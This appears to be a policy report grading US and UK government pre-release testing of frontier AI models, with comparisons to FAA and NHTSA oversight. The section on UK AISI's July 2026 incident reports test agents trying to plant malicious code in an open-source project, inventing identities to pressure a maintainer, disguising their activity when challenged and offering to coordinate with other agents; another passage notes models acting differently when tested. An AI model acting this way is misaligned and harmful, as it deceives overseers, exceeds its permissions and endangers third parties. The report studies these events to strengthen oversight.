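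By September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

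The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to check. UK AISI received Mythos in April and tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. American testers could have gone first both times, so neither case disproves the claim.

Neither company publicly explained what it would do. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic did not immediately reply. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had access.

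Mint took this as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request. That is plausible, but the articles don't give the date of the request, so Anthropic may have acted for another reason. In June the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which would make any company cautious about sharing the next one abroad.

The restriction seems to have been short-lived. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he did not name them all.

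The model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is weak evidence of a reversal because the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came in December, when UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards off. It is still unclear whether American testers had the model first, or whether Anthropic has resumed giving UK AISI early access to its newest models.

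Narayan acknowledged that the British position is weak. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A memorandum between UK AISI and a company offers little protection if the company's own government can stop the handover with a request. To judge a British agreement, a reader needs to know what the US government will allow as well as what the company has promised.

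### Safety rules for the tests themselves

UK AISI discovered on July 28, 2026 that its hacking test that month had gone wrong, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

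In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

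UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. This is only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

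Monitoring was also weak. The activity began on July 25, but nobody noticed it for three days. The alert came from general network security because nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of receiving the alert.

UK AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed tests and their environments. The pause lasted about nine weeks, more than twice the 30 days the American order allowed. An accident in one test can therefore prevent an agency from examining several other models before release.

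On October 23, UK AISI followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. It had also planned an independent review by METR.

On October 16, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded to such incidents by publishing ten practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, agents should be able to reach only approved network addresses, and operators should test their monitors and plan how to shut an agent down. Senior leaders should accept the remaining risk before testing starts or resumes. These practices would have addressed the main failures in the British test, and CAISI could follow them in its own work, but they are voluntary.

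Good records are another safeguard. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber evaluation runs last summer and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Irregular, which runs such tests for AI developers, traced its customers' incidents to one faulty scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on these events, argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" so that the tester can identify the affected runs if a fault is discovered later.

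A government testing agreement could require such records and require the agency to tell the company about any fault it finds in the test setup. The company would need to know for safety reasons and because a faulty setup can make a model look more or less capable than it is. The agreement should also specify who warns outsiders if an agent attacks them. After the July incident, UK AISI contacted GitHub, where the open-source project was hosted, and other affected parties.

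### What 40 evaluations prove

CAISI was active in this period. In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024.

The figure of 40 evaluations appears to combine tests done before and after release. It also doesn't show how much of the industry CAISI covered, since it could mean one test on each of 40 models or ten tests on each of four. Even a precise count would not show whether a company changed anything because of the tests.

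Raconteur reported that UK AISI had evaluated 22 anonymized models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, and had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviors. The tests showed that every model was vulnerable, but without the models' names and the test dates, readers cannot tell whether the companies received the results in time to use them.

Four other figures would reveal more about implementation:

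| Figure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major releases tested beforehand | Major releases tested before launch, divided by all major releases | A company calls a new model a minor update |
| Days of access | Median number of days from first working access to launch | The agency had access but no staff free to test |
| Share of tests finished | Tests completed before launch, divided by tests planned | The agency plans very little |
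| Findings closed | Serious findings whose repair the testers confirmed before launch, divided by all serious findings | Testers lower a finding's severity so that it no longer counts |

An agency could publish these as yearly totals without revealing a weakness in any particular model. The share of major releases tested is probably the best place to start, since it is the hardest to improve by testing a few cooperative companies' models many times. The agency would have to define a major release in advance, and UK AISI's 2024 rule for choosing models would be a reasonable basis.

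For now, outsiders can only estimate the share of models that government agencies test before release. ITPro named five models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September 2026. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and did not receive Mythos 5.1. The article doesn't make clear whether it tested the other three, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so UK AISI could have tested from 20 to 80 percent of these models before release. If every system card gave the dates on which each government agency had access, readers could calculate the share.

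## What aviation and car safety testing show about the four criteria

American aviation and transportation safety testing, which partly inspired Haven's questions, has decades of results that can show whether the four criteria identify what actually protects people. The government must approve a new aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it, while car manufacturers certify their own cars and the government checks some of them afterward.

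### How the government approves an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show through tests, inspections and analysis that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA decides whether it does. A manufacturer that updates an older design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one.

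The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' own employees, who know the aircraft best. Boeing paid these employees, whom it called authorized representatives, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they checked a design. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or critical features for its own staff. But in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

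### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX, the twelfth variation on a design from 1967, received its amended certificate in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

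In October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had information that could have warned the FAA. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff also decided, with an authorized representative's agreement, to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead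 to more scrutiny and more pilot training.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result. The case is especially relevant to AI testing agreements because they require even less disclosure, so a company can give testers everything it promised and still withhold the information they most need.

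The FAA was also badly outnumbered. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the agency's Boeing office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, or one for every 32. The FAA therefore relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA paid it little attention. The agency also delegated more work as the program went on, increasing Boeing's share of certification tasks from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

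More staff might not have been enough, because the FAA did not always share or act on what its experts knew. Its test pilots knew in 2016 that Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, but some of the colleagues who needed to know did not. In other cases, FAA specialists found problems and their managers overruled them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft as examples.

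The FAA had strong powers to hold Boeing accountable. It could refuse a certificate, fine the company or ground its aircraft, but it was reluctant to use these powers. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing. It settled them for $12 million, and Boeing would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits between 2010 and 2015.

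After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the MAX keep flying. In a risk analysis that December, it estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. FAA staff drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. According to Gates, managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

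Timing problems made this worse. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds, but it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. An AI company can create the same gap if it trains a model further after the testers have finished.

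Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report, and its language is harsh, but the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, supports much of its account. In 2021 the office found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's representatives were not adequately independent. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Someone who graded implementation by whether each step took place would therefore have given the MAX good marks.

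Each of Haven's four questions would have exposed a weakness in this system, but only if the person asking had looked past the formal rules. Under those rules, accountability was the FAA's greatest strength, but the agency's powers did little good because officials didn't know enough about MCAS to use them before the first crash and hesitated to use them afterward.

### What Congress changed

Congress passed a reform law, the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, in December 2020. Many of its provisions correspond to specific failures in the MAX case.

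| Failure | New rule |
|---|---|
| Boeing kept back what it knew about MCAS | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail |
| Boeing changed MCAS during certification | Manufacturers must report changes that materially alter what they have submitted, and the FAA must look for such changes at several milestones |
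| Pilots did not know that MCAS existed | Manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they fail |
| The FAA relied on Boeing's assumptions about pilots | The FAA must check assumptions about human behavior before it delegates approval of a critical feature, except for routine tasks |
| Boeing selected its own representatives | The FAA must approve each new one |
| The FAA had too few specialists | Congress authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep them |

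The last figure is nearly three times CAISI's yearly budget, and Congress intended the money only to strengthen an existing regulator's technical staff.

The penalties are less impressive. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds the required information can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. That would have done little to deter Boeing, which stood to lose $200 million on the Southwest contract. The FAA's power to refuse or revoke a certificate is a much greater threat, if the agency is willing to use it.

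The law's treatment of outside experts is a better model for AI agreements. The law created a panel of 24 people to review the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel could decide by majority vote to enter a company's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. The FAA had to publish the panel's report within five days of receiving it. If the agency rejected a recommendation, it had six months to explain why in public. The published AI agreements contain no similar duty to reply.

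Congress gave the FAA 30 days to convene the panel, but the agency took about two years. The experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently. A month earlier, a section of fuselage had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts needed to hold that section in place. This manufacturing fault illustrates why a regulator needs to examine finished products as well as designs, though it is little evidence of whether the FAA had become better at checking designs.

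Other reforms have also been slow. The FAA opened an office in April 2021 to make its supervision of delegated work more consistent. But in June 2026 the inspector general still listed two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One was to update the rule on changes to older designs, which had applied to the MAX.

Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the retesting of the MAX, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A company that has just failed a test has a strong incentive to pass the next one, so an AI agency should design and run its own retests.

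### How the government checks cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum safety standards for cars, but it doesn't approve each model before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. NHTSA then buys some cars from dealers and tests them, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. If a car doesn't meet a standard or has a dangerous defect, the manufacturer must recall it and repair it for free. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

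The agency also publishes the results of crash tests that are more demanding than the law. In the late 1970s it began crashing cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour, when the legal standard used 30. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so the faster test involved 36 percent more energy:

(35 / 30)² ≈ 1.36

A car could therefore be legal to sell and still get a poor result. Since the 1990s NHTSA has converted the results into ratings of one to five stars, which buyers can easily compare.

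These scores are a useful guide to safety in real crashes. In 1994 Charles Kahane of NHTSA studied head-on collisions between cars that had done well in the test and cars that had done badly. After adjusting for weight, he found that belted drivers in the cars that had done well were about 20 to 25 percent less likely to die. Some of the difference may have come from features that the test did not measure, but a good score was still a sign of a safer car.

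The clearest evidence that publishing test results changes designs comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private organization that is funded by insurers and has no legal power over manufacturers. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Most of the first cars it tested did poorly. By 2016 manufacturers had changed the structure of almost 100 models, though no law required them to, and most of those models then earned the top rating.

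Some manufacturers had improved only the side of the car that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven had good ratings on the driver's side, but only one did well enough for a good rating on the passenger's side. The institute then began rating that side too. AI developers could likewise improve only what a well-known safety test measures, which is another reason for an agency to keep some of its tests private.

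Recalls work less well when a manufacturer hides a defect. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for roughly a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The switch could shut off the engine while someone was driving and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million, the maximum at the time. The agency's power to order a recall had done little to protect those drivers because, like the FAA, it had not recognized the danger in time.

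### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Crash tests work partly because engineers know how a given force affects a human body, so they can agree on what counts as a bad result. No such agreement exists on how much help with a pathogen or a cyberattack makes a model too dangerous to release. The difference is smaller when testers have to predict human behavior. Boeing and the FAA could calculate how the 737 MAX would move, but their most serious mistake was misjudging how pilots would respond to a confusing emergency. AI testers face a similar problem when they try to predict what people will do with a model.

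Car safety ratings also work because buyers want to protect themselves and their families. But the people most at risk from an AI model that is good at hacking are usually not its customers, and some customers may even buy it because of a high hacking score. Publishing that score could therefore reward the company for the ability that worries the testers. A rating of the model's safeguards would give the company a better incentive, especially if large customers and insurers paid attention to it.

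Publishing test results is also riskier for AI than for cars, because attackers can use the details of a jailbreak but learn nothing useful from a poor crash test result.

Car software can recognize some tests, though not crash tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. AI models that behave differently when a situation looks like a test are a close parallel, except that Volkswagen's engineers programmed the deception deliberately. AI testers can't easily copy the researchers' method, as UK AISI's July incident showed.

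The biggest difference is what happens after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than a manufacturer can recall a car. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone on the day of the government's order, while many car owners never respond to a recall notice. Manufacturers can now repair some defects with software updates, as Tesla did for about two million cars in December 2023, but they still depend on hardware that has left the factory. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

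Enforcement after sale can replace approval before sale only if the harm appears early, investigators can trace it to the product, and someone can withdraw the product before the harm becomes much worse. Fatal car crashes usually meet the first two conditions because the police record them and defects tend to cause many separate accidents. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause a disaster the first time, and investigators might never find out which model the person used. For that risk, and for any dangerous model with public weights, the important test has to come before release.

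### What an AI agreement can borrow

The most useful lesson from the MAX is that a company should not decide alone which information is significant. A testing agreement could list events the company must always report, such as further training after a test, a new tool, a relaxed filter, or an internal result that contradicts what the company told the testers.

An agency needs no agreement to follow NHTSA's practice of buying the products it tests. It can test released models through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the company, to check whether the public version matches the one it received earlier. It should repeat these tests periodically because the company can change the model at any time. These tests can supplement early access but not replace it.

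The MAX case also supports having more than one capable agency. China, the European Union and Canada could ground the plane without waiting for the FAA to admit that it had approved a dangerous aircraft. UK AISI can provide a similar check on American testers, though the White House's request that the Americans go first weakened that check while the request was in effect. Two agencies that receive a model at the same time can each catch problems the other misses, and neither has to defend the other's earlier decision.

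## Three testing arrangements graded

In September 2024 Haven judged the first American memoranda by her own four questions. She called transparency "a promising start", accountability "the missing link" and implementation "the real challenge", and said the agency was still building its expertise. Much of her assessment has held up, though often for reasons she did not expect.

### The 2024 verdict and what followed

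Haven was encouraged that both Anthropic and OpenAI would submit their models, though Anthropic then had the better record with UK AISI. Those early records were a poor guide to what each company would share two years later. OpenAI's government tests are now probably the best documented of any company's, while Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access.

She also thought CAISI was "likely to share its evaluation tools and results", because NIST had a long tradition of public reporting. CAISI did publish results for a while, first with UK AISI on two American models and later on several Chinese ones. Then, in June 2026, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to unnamed sources. Her expectation was reasonable in 2024, but NIST's record was not enough to predict what a later administration would allow.

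The best example of sharing tools is Inspect, UK AISI's free software for building and running tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

On expertise, Haven described an agency that was reportedly short of money, with a team of technologists, economists and policy experts under Elizabeth Kelly, then its director. Haven thought the team was well placed to develop standards but would struggle to recruit. Money remained a problem, but the agency became skilled enough to correct DeepSeek's account of its own model. Losing two directors in four months has probably hurt the agency as much as low pay.

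Her judgment on accountability still fits the published terms. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST mentions "driving voluntary product improvements", which leaves the company to decide whether to improve anything. She could not have known how much companies would fix without being required to. For example, OpenAI fixed the two weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

Implementation began faster than Haven expected. She warned that the agreement might not be fully workable at first, but CAISI helped test an Anthropic model two months later. The obstacles she listed were practical, but one of the most serious in 2026 was a political one, the White House's request that American testers see new models before UK AISI did.

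Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that British access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the press report of the request on September 24 and the report of its reversal on October 11. The request itself may have lasted longer.

### The grades

The table grades the American memoranda as a reader could have judged them in September 2024, and the American and British arrangements as they stood at the end of 2026. The later American arrangement combines CAISI's agreements with the framework under Executive Order 14409. For both 2026 arrangements, the practice grades use only evidence published that year, because CAISI has since changed its agreements and leadership. A dash means there is too little evidence to grade, and a question mark means an unpublished document could change the grade. The grades do not yet include the limit for independence.

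| Criterion | US, September 2024 | US, end of 2026 | UK, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: promise | 2? Access to major new models before and after release | 1? Agreements "enable" tests before release, but NIST names no models | 1? "Priority technical access" |
| Transparency: practice | – Agreements only three weeks old | 2? CAISI had three American models with outer safeguards off (July) | 3 UK AISI had Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and both Astra models with safeguards off (December) |
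| Expertise: promise | 1? Joint research on how to evaluate models | 2? A 60-day deadline for a classified hacking test | 2 An additional £120 million |
| Expertise: practice | – No results yet under the agreements | 3 Detailed reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (August) | 3 New cyber ranges and detailed results on several models (December) |
| Accountability: promise | 1? CAISI plans to suggest safety improvements | 1? "Voluntary product improvements" | 0? No procedure for findings in the published memoranda |
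| Accountability: practice | – Too early for a repair | 1? Anthropic says CAISI checked its repair of Fable 5 (June) | 2 Public warnings about two OpenAI models (December) |
| Implementation: promise | 0? No schedule or handover procedure | 2? Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | 0? No deadline for handing over a model |
| Implementation: practice | – No completed round | 1? More than 40 evaluations, without names or dates (May) | 3 Tests of Fable 5 and both Astra models before release, but not of Mythos 5.1 (December) |

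The public American promise on access has become vaguer. In 2024 NIST referred to "major new models", so a company would have broken the promise by releasing a new flagship that CAISI had never received. The 2026 announcement contains no promise that is as easy to check. The renegotiated agreements may well keep the earlier wording, but confirming that would require reading them.

Nobody outside the process knows whether any model has gone through the executive order's framework. The American grades for practice are therefore based only on CAISI's work, and the NSA's part is ungraded. The White House accord is not in the table because it gives government testers no access. Its signatories have promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA.

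A 3 means that outsiders can check several examples, even if the testers did not see everything they needed. In November OpenAI announced deeper access for four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, than any published government agreement promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, and can question the engineers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Goodfire will analyze models while they are still in training.

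### Grades that careful judges might change

The American grade for accountability in practice is the hardest to settle. The table gives a 1, though it would be at least a 2 if every use of government power counted. In June 2026 the government got OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 and forced two Anthropic models offline, but nobody has shown that a government test prompted either step. The public also has only Anthropic's word that CAISI checked the repair of Fable 5. One documented CAISI finding from 2026, with the company's response and its date, would raise the grade to 2. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent would have earned a 2 in 2025.

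The British grade for implementation in practice may be too generous, because the scale credits repeated successes without deducting for failures. UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1, did not finish all its work on GPT-6 Astra, and paused its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks. A judge who required an arrangement to be dependable would give the British one a 2.

OpenAI and Anthropic released three models in September besides GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1. If UK AISI tested none of them before release, a 2 would be the better grade.

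The American arrangement's score of 2 for implementation is also debatable. The 30-day maximum is specific, because the government would break the terms by keeping a model for 31 days. But it protects the company's launch date more than the testers' time, so a judge looking for a promise to the testers could reasonably give a 0. If the unpublished framework sets a minimum period, the 2 is justified.

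The process for choosing trusted partners could easily be more specific too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what each organization does, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

### A different assessment of UK AISI

In April 2026 Rost rated UK AISI and five other arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions drawn from political theory. UK AISI received "adequate" for accountability but "failing" for corrigibility, which Rost uses to mean outsiders' power to correct or halt an AI system.

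The first rating looks more favorable than the 0? in the table. Rost divides accountability into three conditions: an overseer can find out what someone did, demand a justification, and impose consequences. A rating of "adequate" requires all three, with only limited gaps. UK AISI can't impose consequences on a company beyond publishing what it found, so "strained" or even "failing" seems to fit these rules better. The paper's list of borderline ratings doesn't include this one.

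This is probably because the evidence for the rating mostly concerns how UK AISI answers to the public. Rost cites its published reports, its free software and its scrutiny by Parliament, and "adequate" is a fair description of that kind of accountability. But Haven wanted to know how a company answers for a problem that the testers find.

The corrigibility rating comes closer to her question. UK AISI "fails" there because it cannot require a change to a model or block its release, which agrees with the 0? for the accountability commitments in the British memoranda. Rost assesses how institutions are designed, not how well they perform, so the repairs that OpenAI made for UK AISI in 2025 would not affect the rating. Under the same approach, the companies' own voluntary commitments are only "strained" on corrigibility, because a company can correct its own models. This is odd, because UK AISI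 tests models from some of the same companies, and its involvement doesn't take that ability away.

Rost also found that if a company refuses access before release, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Such a case arose five months later with the release of Mythos 5.1. A UK AISI director told the chair of a parliamentary committee about it, but the published memoranda did not require him to, and a less prominent refusal might have gone unnoticed. The government could close this gap by having UK AISI report every refusal to the committee, which would not need a new law or the companies' consent.

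Rost was the only rater and wants independent analysts to repeat the exercise. The grades in the table need the same check.

In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also examined these weaknesses in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, the disclosure of incidents or "action when public and company safety assessments differ", the last of which is Haven's accountability question. She had noted in 2024 that the new Labour government intended to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, but two years later the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

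The committee wants a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A law granting those powers would raise the British promise's grade for accountability to 2. But at the start of December, the government was still relying on persuasion. The prime minister had asked companies to be transparent and was offering them UK AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

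### How the ranking changes

The three arrangements can be compared only on their promises, because the 2024 memoranda have no grades for practice. The 2026 American arrangement has the highest average promise grade, at 1.5, followed by the 2024 memoranda at 1.0 and the British arrangement at 0.75. The 2026 arrangement also ranks first by lowest promise grade, with a 1, while the other two tie at 0.

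The two 2026 arrangements can be compared on all eight grades. Averaging ranks is crude, but the results show how much the comparison depends on the rule.

| Rule | US, end of 2026 | UK, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight grades | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| Weakest of all eight grades | 1 | 0 |
| Weakest practice grade | 1 | 2 |
| Average with the limit for independence | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Average with independence as a fifth criterion | 1.3 | 1.7 |

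Britain has the higher average, but the United States ranks higher if each arrangement is judged by the lowest of its eight grades. Each lead depends on a single grade. If UK AISI's practice on implementation earned a 2 instead of a 3, the averages would be equal. The American lead depends on counting "voluntary product improvements" as a promise about accountability. A stricter judge would give that a 0, and the two arrangements would then tie on their lowest grade.

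A test does good only if all four conditions hold, so an arrangement's lowest grade for practice is the best guide to how much protection it provides now. Britain is ahead by that measure. Its zeros for promises matter more for judging what would remain if the companies stopped cooperating.

Accounting for independence increases the British lead. The limit on agencies that have published no unwelcome finding lowers CAISI's practice grade for expertise from 3 to 2, while UK AISI keeps its 3.

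If independence were a separate criterion, both countries would get a 0 for promises, because no published term protects the testers from their own government. In practice, CAISI would get a 0? and UK AISI would get a 3 for publishing awkward results about two OpenAI models. Both arrangements would then have at least one 0, so comparing their lowest grades would no longer distinguish them.

At the end of November UK AISI published the letter in which de Zoete and Burnikell briefed the prime minister on the growing risks of AI. The letter was a serious public warning, but it is weaker evidence of UK AISI's independence than it first seems. The prime minister had asked de Zoete and Burnikell to publish it, so it doesn't show that UK AISI could publish something he wanted to keep quiet. CAISI's grades for independence are based on what the agency has published, so they would be the same without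 the unnamed officials' account of White House supervision in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).
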